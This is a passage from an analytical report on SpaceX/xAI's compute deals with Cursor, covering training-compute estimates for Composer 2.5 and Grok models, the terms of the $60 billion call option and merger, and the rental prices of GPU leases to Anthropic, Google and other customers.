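The table shows the compute available in 30 days across the range consistent with Kay's report, with each Blackwell GPU counted as 2.5 H100s. The 11% column shows the compute available if Cursor used the GPUs as inefficiently as xAI did.

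| GPUs | At 11% utilisation | At 35% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 H100s | 0.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.8 × 10²⁵ |
| 30,000 H100s | 0.9 × 10²⁵ | 2.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 30,000 Blackwell GPUs | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 6.8 × 10²⁵ |
| 90,000 Blackwell GPUs | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | 20.4 × 10²⁵ |

Cursor would probably have done better than 11%, since it brought its own training software. It had written much of that software specifically for Blackwell GPUs, and some of it used 4-bit numbers, so the Hopper GPUs that made up most of the original Colossus were a poor fit. The roughly 30,000 GB200s there would have suited Cursor better, as would the newer GPUs at Colossus II.

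Cursor says 85% of the compute for Composer 2.5 went into Cursor's own training, which leaves 15% for Kimi. Moonshot has said that it trained Kimi on about 30 trillion tokens over two generations. At six operations per token for each of Kimi's 32 billion active weights, that is about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. If that is 15% of the total, Composer 2.5 took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, of which Cursor's share was 3.3 × 10²⁵.

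The 30,000 H100s in the example would need about 36 days to do Cursor's share. This estimate is rough because Cursor has not explained how it counts compute, and reinforcement learning often uses GPUs less efficiently than pretraining. But it suggests tens of thousands of GPUs was a sensible number for a model like Composer 2.5. The same method gives about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations for Cursor's own training of Composer 2, so Cursor roughly doubled its training compute in two months.

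Besides training runs, Cursor's uses for GPUs include serving customers, comparing versions of a model, generating and marking tasks, and running research experiments. ZenML's *Scaling Model Training Through Recursive Self-Improvement and Agent-Driven Research Automation* (2026) summarises a talk in which Robinson listed these uses. Cursor wanted enough GPUs for several large training runs at once, so that its researchers would not have to wait for each other.

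### How much of Composer 2.5 Cursor trained on Colossus

Cursor has not said whether it trained any of Composer 2.5 on Colossus. The model's release post mentions xAI's GPUs only in connection with a larger model still in training. Kay reported only a plan to use the GPUs for Composer 2.5.

According to ZenML's summary, Colossus helped Cursor release models such as Composer 2.5. The summary is weak evidence because it dates Composer 2.5 to May 2024 and names Qwen, not Kimi, as an example of the open models Cursor had relied on.

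Cursor is unlikely to have done all of the work there, because it signed its agreement with SpaceX on 19 April, at most six weeks before the release. A large enough block of Blackwell GPUs could have done the calculations in days, but Cursor also needed time to set up its software, test the model and prepare it for customers. It had probably started the continued pretraining elsewhere.

Cursor could have used Colossus for part of the reinforcement learning fairly easily, without moving the whole run to Memphis. For Composer 2, it had already divided the work among GPUs in three regions. One cluster updated the weights while others, in the United States and Europe, ran the model to produce new attempts. After each update, the training cluster uploaded only the changes, which came to a few gigabytes for a model with a trillion weights. The other clusters downloaded them from ordinary cloud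 storage, so they needed no direct connection to the training cluster. The most likely answer is that Cursor used Colossus for some of the later work on Composer 2.5, but no published evidence confirms it.

### The larger model trained with xAI

Cursor was much clearer about its next project. In the Composer 2.5 post, it announced that it was training a significantly larger model from scratch with xAI, using ten times as much compute and the GPUs at Colossus II. Training from scratch meant Cursor would no longer depend on Kimi. According to ZenML, Cursor also wanted a model that could do more than write code, and full control over pretraining.

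This project explains Cursor's need for xAI better than Composer 2.5 does. Ten times the estimate for Composer 2.5 is about 3.8 × 10²⁶ operations, which would take the 30,000 H100s from the earlier example 14 months. Competitors would have released several new models by then. At the same utilisation, 100,000 Blackwell GPUs would take about 51 days.

besthub.dev's *Cursor Unveils 1.5‑Trillion‑Parameter Model Trained on 100K GPUs After Musk’s Acquisition* covers a presentation by Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive. Truell said the companies had trained the model on more than 100,000 GPUs, with 10 to 20 times the compute of Cursor's earlier work. At 1.5 trillion weights it would be about 1.4 times the size of Kimi. The presentation also compared the model's scale to that of Opus and GPT-5.5, and some observers asked for evidence, since Anthropic and OpenAI do not publish the sizes of those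 models.

On 8 July, xAI and Cursor released Grok 4.5. Cursor's *Presentamos Grok 4.5* describes it as a mixture-of-experts model that the two companies trained jointly, partly on trillions of tokens from Cursor. The data recorded how programmers and AI agents worked together, which public code does not show. The training also included scientific papers and other material that Cursor had not used for Composer.

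Grok 4.5 is probably the model Cursor announced in May, although neither company has clearly said so. The GPU counts don't quite match. Constellation Research's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5* (2026) quotes xAI as saying it used "tens of thousands of NVIDIA GB300 GPUs", while Truell spoke of more than 100,000 GPUs. He may have included GPUs that generated attempts for reinforcement learning, or converted the total into H100s, in which case 40,000 GB300s would be enough. He may also have been describing a different model.

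### What the companies had released by December 2026

Musk called Grok 4.5 "an Opus-class model", as quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Martin Peers of The Information was less impressed and pointed out that xAI was late to the market for coding models. But he saw the release as a reminder that xAI was still trying to build its own AI business as well as renting out its computers.

Grok 4.5's scores support a more modest claim than Musk's. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 scored 66.7% on CursorBench, compared with 67.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On DeepSWE, another software engineering test, Grok 4.5 scored 54% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73%. On a new version of Terminal-Bench, they scored 15.7% and 34.6%. Grok 4.5 did best on the test built from Cursor's own work, which is unsurprising for a model trained on so much Cursor data.

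Grok 4.6 followed on 12 August, just before SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor. xAI gave it a longer round of supplementary training and used Grok 4.5 to rewrite many of its training examples. Its DeepSWE score rose to 65.9%, and it scored 61 on Artificial Analysis' general index of intelligence, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. Cursor called the model "an early look" at what the company could build as part of SpaceX.

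xAI moved to a new, larger base model for Grok 4.7, which it released on 21 September after a longer run of reinforcement learning. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) gives these results for coding:

| Benchmark | Grok 4.6 | Grok 4.7 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench 4.0 | 40.4% | 46.3% | 41.7% | 51.8% |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 65.2% | 71.0% | 72.7% | 70.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 20.3% | 38.0% | 37.3% | 57.9% |

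Grok 4.7 had caught up with GPT-5.6 Sol, but Anthropic's Fable 5.1 was still well ahead on two of the three tests. xAI left OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra out of this table but included it in a chart about office work. Grok's main advantage was its price of $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, compared with $10 and $50 for Fable 5.1. Cursor now had a strong model from its parent company that it could sell for far less than Anthropic's best.

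Composer 2.5 remained on sale as the cheaper choice, and Cursor's Composer page listed no successor. On 30 November the company renamed its product Grok Build (Bonifacic, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, Engadget, 2026). The product still offers models from Anthropic and Google. OpenAI had planned to withdraw its models on 12 November, but AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026) reports that OpenAI extended Cursor's access without setting a new end date.

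## The compute agreement and what each side gave

SpaceX and Cursor signed two contracts on 19 April 2026. The compute agreement let Cursor use SpaceX's GPUs, and the call option gave SpaceX the right to buy Cursor. The only fees in SpaceX's summary of the contracts are those SpaceX might owe Cursor, totalling $10 billion. It is unclear whether Cursor paid any rent, although Kay's story had presented the GPUs as a source of revenue for xAI.

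### What the compute agreement covers

SpaceX summarised the compute agreement in the amended prospectus it filed on 3 June. Besides providing GPUs, SpaceX would work with Cursor to improve existing models, including Grok, and the two companies might develop new models and related products together. The summary doesn't include the number or type of GPUs, a price for using them, or the length of the agreement.

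SpaceX was much more specific about its contracts with Anthropic, which it described under a separate heading for compute services to third parties. It gave the number of GPUs, a fee of $1.25 billion a month, an end date and a notice period, and stated that Anthropic would keep the rights to its own models and data, all of which are ordinary rental terms. SpaceX put the Cursor deal under the heading "Collaboration with Cursor" and called it an extension of its strategy of owning compute, models and applications.

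If SpaceX and Cursor had trained a model together and SpaceX had then decided not to buy Cursor, they would have needed rules about who could use and sell the model. SpaceX's summary does not mention any.

The merger agreement that SpaceX filed on 16 June refers to some provisions of the compute agreement, though SpaceX did not attach the compute agreement itself. One provision allows SpaceX to end the compute agreement over a "specified material breach". Others set out a fee for services that Cursor provides. Benzinga's *Why Did SpaceX Buy Cursor?* (2026) was therefore nearly right in reporting that the filing did not disclose the compute agreement's terms.

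### Whether Cursor paid rent

Under the compute agreement, Cursor used the GPUs and also supplied services to SpaceX for payment, so the deal was more than a GPU rental. SpaceX's summary suggests that the services included helping to improve Grok.

Cursor could still have paid cash for the GPUs, with SpaceX owing it separately for its work. It could also have paid a reduced rate, or paid nothing and given SpaceX its work and data in exchange. Kay's later statement that Cursor was leasing compute suggests a cash rent, but a journalist might use "leasing" for any of these arrangements. SpaceX may have left Cursor's rent out of the summary because it was too small to interest investors. A rent of $300 million a year, for example, would have been 2% of the $15 billion a year that Anthropic had agreed to pay.

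At least part of the arrangement was probably an exchange rather than a cash rental. Grok 4.5, which the two companies trained together, was SpaceX's product as well as Cursor's, so it would have been odd for SpaceX to charge Cursor the full market rent for training it. Cursor had also just given up a $2 billion funding round and was barely making a gross profit. A cash rent makes more sense for Composer, which Cursor trained for its own use.

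Exchanging GPUs for data would have suited both companies in April. xAI had GPUs that it was using badly, so it gave up little by lending some to Cursor. Cursor could share its data and still use it. The exchange became more expensive for SpaceX in May, when Anthropic's contracts showed how much cash a tenant would pay for GPUs.

### The call option and the $10 billion

Index.vn described the Cursor deal as a 12-month call option and reported that SpaceX had paid $10 billion upfront for it. A call option gives the buyer the right, but not the obligation, to buy something at a price fixed in advance. The buyer normally pays for this right at the start and loses the money if it decides not to buy.

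That account is wrong. According to SpaceX's prospectus, Cursor would be entitled to the $10 billion only if SpaceX chose to end the option agreement, or if Cursor ended it because SpaceX had seriously breached it and failed to fix the breach after notice. Of that sum, $1.5 billion would be a fee for ending the option, and the other $8.5 billion would be deferred payment for Cursor's services under the compute agreement. SiliconANGLE got the basic point right in April, when it reported that SpaceX would pay the $10 billion if it decided against an acquisition.

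SpaceX would owe the $10 billion only if it declined to buy Cursor, so buying at $60 billion makes financial sense if it values the company at more than $50 billion. Suppose it valued Cursor at $55 billion. Buying would cost it $5 billion more than the company was worth, but declining would cost $10 billion. If SpaceX had instead paid a nonrefundable $10 billion upfront, it would not spend another $60 billion to buy Cursor.

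The terms of the option helped push SpaceX towards buying Cursor. Ownership cost $50 billion more than the $10 billion collaboration, but SpaceX could pay the extra in new shares. Once SpaceX had gone public, it would have had to pay the $10 billion in cash, using up 13% of the $75 billion it had hoped to raise from its share sale. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon Musk Just Revealed the Future of SpaceX* (2026) overlooked this difference when it argued that SpaceX had passed up a much cheaper collaboration for full ownership at six times the cost, and called the purchase a "conviction trade, not a hedge".

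ABI Research's *SpaceX Signs US$60 Billion Merger Agreement with Cursor* (2026) calls the whole $10 billion a breakup fee, although SpaceX and Cursor agreed to treat 85% of it as payment for services. SpaceX has not explained the split, but one possible reason is that courts can refuse to enforce a fee that looks like a penalty. A $1.5 billion termination fee is 2.5% of Cursor's $60 billion price, which is ordinary for a takeover, while a $10 billion fee would be nearly 17%. The other $8.5 billion would be easier to defend as payment for work Cursor had done.

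The merger agreement kept the $10 billion fee and added a smaller one, payable if competition authorities blocked the purchase. The table shows what SpaceX would have owed in different circumstances.

| What happens | Termination fee | Fee for Cursor's services | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX ends the option agreement | $1.5 billion | $8.5 billion | $10 billion |
| Cursor ends the option agreement over a serious breach by SpaceX | $1.5 billion | $8.5 billion | $10 billion |
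| Cursor ends the merger agreement because SpaceX breaches it or fails to complete the purchase | $1.5 billion | $8.5 billion | $10 billion |
| Competition law prevents the merger | $0.6 billion | $3.4 billion | $4 billion |
| SpaceX ends both the compute and merger agreements over a specified breach | None | None | None |
| SpaceX completes the purchase | None | None | None; Cursor's owners receive SpaceX shares |

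Cursor had a strong reason to keep to the compute agreement, because a specified breach could have cost it both the $60 billion sale and the $10 billion fee.

### What SpaceX gained besides money

SpaceX told investors that it expected Cursor's data to improve the training of its models, including Grok. The data it listed were programmers' prompts, their repeated attempts at a task, and their decisions about how to structure software.

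Suppose a programmer asks Cursor to fix a fault in a payment system. The programmer rejects the model's first attempt and explains why, then accepts the second after editing two lines, and the program passes its tests. An AI developer can use that exchange to train a model. The rejected and accepted attempts show which answer the programmer preferred, the edits show what was still wrong, and the tests give a score that software can calculate. SpaceX gave similar reasons for its interest in coding, citing quick feedback and results that software can check.

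SpaceX used the data, beginning with Grok 4.5. Autobound (2026) reports that a later Grok model card (a developer's description of a model) disclosed training on anonymised records of work in Cursor. SpaceX also wanted Cursor's customers, so Autobound overstates its case when it argues that SpaceX was buying data and not a product.

xAI had few business customers, while more than a million people used Cursor every day. SpaceX expected the partnership to put its models in front of programmers while they worked. People who use a coding tool all day also send it a steady stream of requests, and SpaceX mentioned this "sustained inference demand" as another attraction. That was useful to a company with GPUs to spare. Cursor's customers could choose other companies' models, however, so SpaceX still had to offer one they wanted.

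SpaceX also gained people who knew how to train coding models. Joint development gave xAI's engineers access to their methods before any purchase. Before the merger agreement was signed, some Cursor employees who owned shares signed "revest agreements". Benzinga explains that companies commonly use these to keep important employees after a takeover. An employee typically agrees that keeping shares they already own will again depend on staying for a certain time. Cursor's research team was small, so SpaceX could have lost much of the expertise it was paying for if a few people left.

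### Why SpaceX did not buy Cursor in April

The share sale best explains why SpaceX took an option instead of buying Cursor immediately. ABI Research reports that SpaceX had until 30 days after its initial public offering to use the option. SpaceX used it within four days of the offering.

Waiting made it easier to pay in shares. While SpaceX was private, the two companies would have had to agree on what its shares were worth. After the offering, they could use the market price, as they did in the contract.

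Waiting also reduced the risk of delaying the share sale. Rule 3-05, a US securities rule, can require a company selling shares to publish audited accounts for a large business it is buying. Under the merger agreement, SpaceX could withdraw if it was still private and Cursor missed the deadline for providing accounts prepared under this rule. Cursor's end-of-April balance sheet was unaudited, so buying Cursor that spring might have forced SpaceX to wait for an audit while it was preparing to sell shares. SpaceX has not given this as its reason for waiting.

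The merger agreement often refers to a public offering. These references are probably left over from April, when the lawyers prepared the agreement without knowing whether SpaceX would be private or public when it bought Cursor. Benzinga noticed them and asked whether SpaceX had been collecting AI businesses ahead of a possible listing, although SpaceX had already listed by then. An example calculation of the price of a Cursor share assumes a closing date of 10 April, which suggests that the companies were discussing a price before Kay's story appeared.

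SpaceX's prospectus disclosed its option to buy Cursor, including the $60 billion valuation and the fees, so people who bought shares in the offering knew that SpaceX might soon issue many more to pay for the purchase.

Another possibility is that the option gave SpaceX a trial period, in which the companies could work together and SpaceX could pay $10 billion and leave if the results were poor. Cursor wrote in August that the acquisition process had started with the April partnership, which is consistent with both a trial and a purchase that the companies had largely settled in April. SpaceX could examine Cursor's documents in an online data room before signing, so it did not need a trial to learn the basics.

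The trial would also have been short. SpaceX announced its decision 58 days after signing the option and about three weeks before the release of Grok 4.5. Its engineers could follow the training from inside, so they may have learned a good deal about Cursor's team, but SpaceX decided before it knew whether customers liked the first joint model.

Martin Peers of The Information argued that Musk was considering a SpaceX purchase of Cursor mainly because xAI could not catch up with the leading companies in coding. He noted that Musk had recently said xAI needed to be "rebuilt from the foundations up". Bloomberg's *SpaceX Has Deal for Right to Acquire Cursor for $60 Billion* (2026) also described the deal as part of an effort to catch up.

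SpaceX preferred to describe the deal as vertical integration, meaning that one company owns several stages of making and selling a product. Both descriptions can be true. SpaceX would have had much less reason to spend $60 billion on a coding product if xAI had already had a successful one. But Peers's claim that xAI could not have caught up by itself can't be tested, because SpaceX never let it try for long.

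### Whether Cursor was worth $60 billion

PitchBook (2026) was sceptical from the start. It calculated that the price was 30 times Cursor's $2 billion revenue run rate. It also thought SpaceX was betting that computing power was what limited a product's success, at a time when Anthropic and OpenAI were releasing new features at a record pace.

Other investors had also been ready to pay a high multiple for Cursor, which had been about to raise money at a valuation of $50 billion, or 25 times the same revenue. SpaceX's price was 20% higher, but SpaceX would also get control of the company, for which buyers usually pay extra. The comparison helps explain the price, though the investors in the abandoned funding round could have been overpaying too.

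PitchBook's point about computing power is a more serious objection. Cursor was short of GPUs, and its own experiments showed that more training improved its models. But Anthropic had also overtaken it with a popular coding agent, and GPUs alone would not help Cursor design a better product. The joint models available by autumn partly supported both sides, since they were cheap and competitive but did not lead overall.

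PitchBook described the $10 billion fee as a hedge because it allowed SpaceX to avoid spending the full $60 billion. SpaceX had that protection in April but gave it up in June when it committed to the merger.

Asplund argues for the deal by comparing it with SpaceX's rocket business. He says SpaceX cut the cost of reaching orbit from $10,000 per kilogram to about $100 by controlling each stage of production, and could apply the same method to AI. SpaceX's prospectus reports a smaller saving from reusable rockets, about 85% compared with a historical average of $18,500 per kilogram, which implies a cost of roughly $2,800 per kilogram.

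The comparison is also imperfect because SpaceX makes its own rocket engines but buys its GPUs from Nvidia, as its competitors can. It plans to make chips with Tesla and Intel but expects to keep buying many from other companies. For now, owning Cursor saves SpaceX the profit margin that Cursor used to pay outside model developers, but not the margin that SpaceX pays Nvidia.

The Next Web's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal* (2026) explains how a market change could support either side. Businesses were beginning to use open-source harnesses, the software that gives a model tools and manages its work. These can send easy jobs to cheap models, and some users claimed to have cut their costs by 97%. If customers choose tools mainly by the cost of each completed task, a company with its own GPUs may be able to offer lower prices. But if good harnesses are free, $60 billion is a lot to pay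 for a company whose main product includes one.

Owning GPUs is also a limited advantage. SpaceX pays no rent when Cursor uses its GPUs, but it gives up what another customer would have paid for them. Unless Cursor earns more from a GPU than Anthropic or Google would pay to use it, SpaceX would make more money by renting it out.

### The merger and its completion

SpaceX used its option before signing the merger agreement on 16 June. Under that agreement, a SpaceX subsidiary called X67 would merge into Anysphere, leaving SpaceX as Anysphere's only owner. Cursor had 48 hours to deliver written approval from shareholders with a majority of the votes.

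The agreement fixed Cursor's value at $60 billion, so the number of SpaceX shares its owners would receive depended on SpaceX's share price. Each Cursor share was valued at $60 billion divided by the total number of Cursor shares, including those that employees could obtain through stock options. Owners would receive that amount per share in SpaceX stock, valued at its average closing price, weighted by trading volume, over the seven trading days before completion.

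For example, if there were 200 million Cursor shares, each would be worth $300. A Cursor shareholder would get 2.22 SpaceX shares for each Cursor share if SpaceX's average share price were $135, and three if it were $100. SpaceX's existing shareholders therefore carried the risk of a fall in the price before completion, because SpaceX would have to issue more shares. Cursor's shareholders carried the risk of a fall after completion.

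SpaceX also accepted some of the risk that Cursor's suppliers would object to the deal. Merger agreements usually let the buyer withdraw if the other company's business suffers serious harm. SpaceX and Cursor generally excluded harm caused by the deal's effect on Cursor's relationships, including those with its "model partners". If Anthropic or OpenAI had stopped supplying Cursor because of the deal, SpaceX would probably still have had to complete the purchase. OpenAI did later decide to withdraw its models.

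The companies gave themselves 270 days to complete the merger, with extensions of up to another 180 days if competition authorities had not approved it. They completed it in 59 days. The Next Web reported that the merger took effect on 14 August, the day after Cursor announced its acquisition of a company called Firetiger.

According to MENA Startup Digest's *SpaceX Completes $60B Acquisition of AI Coding Startup Cursor* (2026), Cursor's shareholders received about 389 million SpaceX shares. SpaceX was trading at $136.20 when The Next Web reported the completion, which made those shares worth about $53 billion. The merger agreement counted employees' stock options and similar awards as part of the $60 billion, so these probably make up the remaining $7 billion or so.

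### Why rent from Cursor no longer counts as revenue

SpaceX could count any rent Cursor paid before 14 August as revenue, because Cursor was still an outside customer. If Cursor paid with services or data, SpaceX might have been able to count their estimated value, because accounting rules allow some non-cash payments to count as revenue. After the merger, neither kind of payment could add to the revenue SpaceX reports to investors.

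A parent company has to publish consolidated accounts, which treat it and the companies it controls as one business. Its accountants add up the revenue and costs of all the companies, then remove payments between them. Otherwise a parent could increase its reported revenue just by charging a subsidiary more.

The table shows how this works with invented figures, in millions of dollars for one quarter. Cursor pays SpaceX rent of $100 million.

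| | SpaceX without Cursor | Cursor | Removed | Consolidated accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue from outside customers | 900 | 500 | 0 | 1,400 |
| Rent received from Cursor | 100 | 0 | −100 | 0 |
| Rent paid to SpaceX | 0 | −100 | +100 | 0 |
| Other costs | −800 | −450 | 0 | −1,250 |
| Profit or loss | 200 | −50 | 0 | 150 |

The rent is revenue for SpaceX and a cost for Cursor, so removing it leaves the consolidated profit unchanged. If SpaceX charged Cursor $300 million instead, SpaceX's profit would rise to $400 million and Cursor's loss would grow to $250 million, but the consolidated profit would still be $150 million.

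In the quarter from July to September, SpaceX could count any rent from Cursor as revenue only for the first 44 days. From 14 August, it had to include Cursor's own revenue and costs. At the $2 billion annual rate Cursor had reached in the spring, its customers would add about $500 million of revenue in a full quarter. Payments to Anthropic for its models would still count as costs, and Anthropic's rent to SpaceX would still count as revenue, because Anthropic is a separate company.

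## How much rent the GPUs could earn

At the March 2026 rental price of an H100, tens of thousands of GPUs would have earned xAI about $34 million to $154 million a month. Newer GPUs cost more to rent, and SpaceX's later contracts were priced even higher, at about $5.27 per GPU-hour for Anthropic and $11.46 for Google.

### The rent formula

The rent from a group of GPUs is:

monthly rent = number of GPUs × 730 hours × share of hours paid for × price per GPU-hour

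A year has 8,760 hours, so an average month has 730. A customer that reserves a block of GPUs pays for every hour, even when they are idle, so the share of hours paid for is 100%. The share is lower for a company that rents out GPUs for a few hours at a time, because it has gaps between customers. MFU doesn't affect the rent, so a tenant that runs its GPUs at 11% MFU pays the same as one that runs them at 40%.

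SemiAnalysis reportedly put the average price of an H100 at $2.35 an hour in March. For 20,000 reserved GPUs, that gives:

20,000 × 730 × 100% × $2.35 ≈ $34 million a month.

For 90,000 GPUs, the rent is $154 million. If xAI had sold only 80% of the hours, the two figures would fall to $27 million and $124 million.

Blackwell GPUs would have earned more. In a July SemiAnalysis report, *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity*, Nishball, Cheang and Fong (2026) put GB300 rent at $6.75 an hour on a one-year contract and about $4.00 on a six-year one. The table shows the monthly rent at all three prices if the customer pays for every hour.

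| GPUs | H100 at $2.35 | GB300 at $4.00 | GB300 at $6.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | $34 million | $58 million | $99 million |
| 50,000 | $86 million | $146 million | $246 million |
| 90,000 | $154 million | $263 million | $443 million |

The highest figure is 13 times the lowest, and every one of them is consistent with Kay's report.

The market prices are uncertain too, because owners and customers negotiate most rentals privately. SemiAnalysis compiles an index from contract prices it collects, but in a separate article about SpaceX, it used a deliberately conservative price of $3 per GPU-hour for a large group of GB300s. Its prices for the same GPU can therefore differ by a factor of two, depending on the contract and the purpose of the estimate.

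### An estimate from April

On 16 April, the technology blog Next Big Future estimated xAI's possible rental income. According to an automated summary of the article, xAI could earn $280 million to $800 million a month from 200,000 GPUs, at $2.50 to $18 an hour.

That estimate covers 200,000 GPUs, far more than the tens of thousands in Kay's report. If Cursor rented 20,000 of them, it would pay a tenth of the total, or $28 million to $80 million a month. For 90,000 GPUs, it would pay $126 million to $360 million a month.

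The totals also don't match the hourly prices. Renting 200,000 GPUs for a month comes to 146 million GPU-hours, so the two totals work out to about $1.90 and $5.50 an hour. At the stated prices of $2.50 and $18, the GPUs would earn $365 million and $2.6 billion a month.

Unsold hours could explain the lower total, because xAI would earn $280 million at $2.50 an hour if customers paid for 77% of the time. But at $18 an hour, xAI would earn $800 million if customers paid for only 30% of the time. The blog may instead have assumed a mixture of prices, since renting about a fifth of the GPUs at $18 and the rest at $2.50 would produce roughly $800 million. The summary may have left out an assumption of this kind.

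The blog's upper total underestimated what SpaceX would earn from all its GPUs. By September, SpaceX had signed contracts worth more than four times that total, or $3.43 billion a month at their full fees. It had leased out more than twice as many GPUs as the blog assumed. Anthropic's price was close to the higher of the two prices implied by the blog's totals, and Google's was about twice as high.

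### Anthropic's lease

Anthropic agreed in May to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with lower fees in May and June while SpaceX made the GPUs available. The passage Willison quoted from the first public prospectus gave the fee but not the number of GPUs, so commentators had to find a number elsewhere.

Many used 220,000. The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* gives more than 220,000 as the number of GPUs at the original Colossus, all of which Anthropic was getting. Harmon (2026), in *Anthropic Will Pay $40 Billion to Rent 220,000 GPUs From a Rival*, used that number to calculate a price of $7.78 an hour:

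$1.25 billion ÷ (220,000 × 730) ≈ $7.78.

Harmon noted that this was about double what Amazon's cloud business charged for an H100 without a long-term contract, and saw the difference as the price of guaranteed access to a huge number of GPUs.

But Anthropic's contracts also covered GPUs at Colossus II. SpaceX's amended prospectus, filed a week after Harmon's article, gave a total of about 325,000:

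$1.25 billion ÷ (325,000 × 730) ≈ $5.27.

Harmon had in effect divided the rent for GPUs at two sites by the number of GPUs at one. At $5.27, Anthropic was paying about a third more than Amazon's H100 price, and some of the GPUs Anthropic rented were newer than the H100. Alderson and Wccftech kept using the 220,000 figure after SpaceX published the larger one.

According to SpaceX's description of the lease, the fee also covers ordinary processors, storage and high-speed networking, so $5.27 is the price of a GPU plus its share of that equipment.

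### Google's lease

Google agreed in June to pay $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029, or about $30 billion in total, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026). It would get about 110,000 GPUs:

$920 million ÷ (110,000 × 730) ≈ $11.46.

SpaceX had until 30 September to provide the GPUs, and would charge Google a lower fee until then. If it missed the deadline, Google could end the agreement after a one-month grace period, or take fewer GPUs and pay proportionately less, Dallas Express reported.

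A Google spokesperson quoted in The Decoder's *SpaceX signs $920 million per month deal with Google* said the lease would provide temporary "bridge capacity" for Gemini Enterprise, Google's AI agent platform for businesses. A company that needs GPUs only until its own are available may pay a price that would be too high for permanent use.

Google also owned about 5% of SpaceX, so it had a reason to want the share sale to succeed. At a valuation of $1.7 trillion, its stake was worth about $85 billion. If the lease raised SpaceX's value by just 1%, Google would gain $850 million on paper, nearly a month's rent. There is no evidence that Google overpaid for this reason, but its rent is a less reliable guide to market rates than rent paid by a customer without a stake.

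### Reflection and an unnamed customer

Reflection, an Nvidia-backed startup that develops open models, signed a much smaller lease in June. It agreed to pay $150 million a month from 1 July 2026 through 2029 for GB300s and other hardware at Colossus II, according to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026). Axios does not give the number of GPUs, but $150 million would pay for about 30,000 at SemiAnalysis's one-year price of $6.75, about 18,000 at Google's price, or about 51,000 at $4.00.

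SpaceX signed another large lease in early September. According to The News International's *SpaceX landed its fourth billion-dollar AI customer* (2026), its finance chief, Bret Johnsen, told a Goldman Sachs conference that the customer, which he did not name, would pay $1.11 billion a month from 1 December. The customer could be Microsoft. The Information's *How SpaceX’s AI Unit Turned Itself Into an AI Cloud Firm* reports that Microsoft discussed leasing capacity from SpaceX over the summer, but does not identify it as the customer.

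| Customer | Full monthly fee | GPUs | Price per GPU-hour | Period at full fee | When either side can leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $1.25 billion | About 325,000 | $5.27 | July 2026 to May 2029 | 90 days' notice after the first three months |
| Google | $920 million | About 110,000 | $11.46 | October 2026 to June 2029 | 90 days' notice after 31 December 2026 |
| Reflection | $150 million | Not published | Unknown | July 2026 through 2029 | 90 days' notice after the first three months |
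| Unnamed customer | $1.11 billion | Not published | Unknown | From 1 December 2026 | Not published |

The four fees add up to $41.2 billion a year. ServerNews' *SpaceX/xAI заполучила загадочного заказчика, который будет приносить ей $13,3 млрд в год* (2026), a Russian-language report, cites Johnsen for almost the same total, $41.1 billion. The match suggests that SpaceX had no other large leases at the time. It also shows that Johnsen's figure was a projection, since neither Google nor the unnamed customer was paying its full fee yet in September.

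### How much of the rent was guaranteed

The leases to Anthropic, Google and Reflection would bring in about $81 billion over their full terms. But SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in August that the cloud agreements SpaceX signed from April to June included only $14.1 billion in contracted sales.

The notice periods probably explain the difference. Each customer has to stay for about three months and then give 90 days' notice, which makes six months. Six months of full fees from all three comes to:

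6 × ($1.25 billion + $0.92 billion + $0.15 billion) ≈ $13.9 billion.

The total is very close to $14.1 billion, though the exact figure depends on the reduced fees at the start. Accountants generally leave out payments that a customer can avoid by cancelling without a penalty, so SpaceX could therefore count on about a sixth of the headline amount.

The first version of the prospectus described a contract that Anthropic or SpaceX could leave on 90 days' notice, and did not mention a minimum period. The amended version added a minimum period covering the first three months. This gave investors slightly more certainty about a contract with nearly three years to run.

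Customers have a good reason to leave if market prices fall. Nishball and colleagues' prices imply that they expect a large fall. If a GB300 earns $6.75 in its first year and averages $4.00 over six years, it must average about $3.45 in the other five. A tenant paying $11.46 could then save a lot by moving, or use the threat of leaving to negotiate a lower price.

SpaceX can also give notice, and it told investors that it might take GPUs back for its own AI work. This right protects SpaceX if Grok becomes more popular or market prices rise. It also makes the GPUs less valuable to a tenant, because a company that runs its product on them could have only three months to find replacements.

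SiliconANGLE reported that SpaceX's new rental agreements brought in $1.6 billion from April to June. From July to September, the full fees from Anthropic and Reflection came to $4.2 billion, and Google also paid a reduced fee. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reports revenue for the same quarter of $7.56 billion for SpaceX's AI segment and $14.6 billion for the whole company.

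Those figures cast doubt on Udinmwen's report that renting out compute brought in more than half of SpaceX's revenue. Even if Google had paid its full fee all quarter, the three leases would have produced just under $7 billion, or 48% of revenue. The AI segment, which also includes Grok and X, produced 52%, so Udinmwen may have been describing the whole segment.

### Why the prices differ

Google's price per GPU-hour is more than twice Anthropic's, and the type of GPU probably accounts for most of the gap. Anthropic leased all of the original Colossus, which had about 200,000 Hopper GPUs and 30,000 Blackwells. The remaining 95,000 of Anthropic's 325,000 GPUs would be Blackwells at Colossus II. If each Blackwell counts as 2.5 H100s, Anthropic has the equivalent of about 512,500 H100s and pays $3.34 an hour for each.

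SpaceX has not said which GPUs Google gets. Alderson guessed from the price that they are GB200s. That is reasonable, because $11.46 would be almost five times the March price of an H100. If all 110,000 are Blackwells, they are equivalent to 275,000 H100s, and Google pays $4.58 per H100 equivalent. Google's price is then 37% higher than Anthropic's, instead of 117%.

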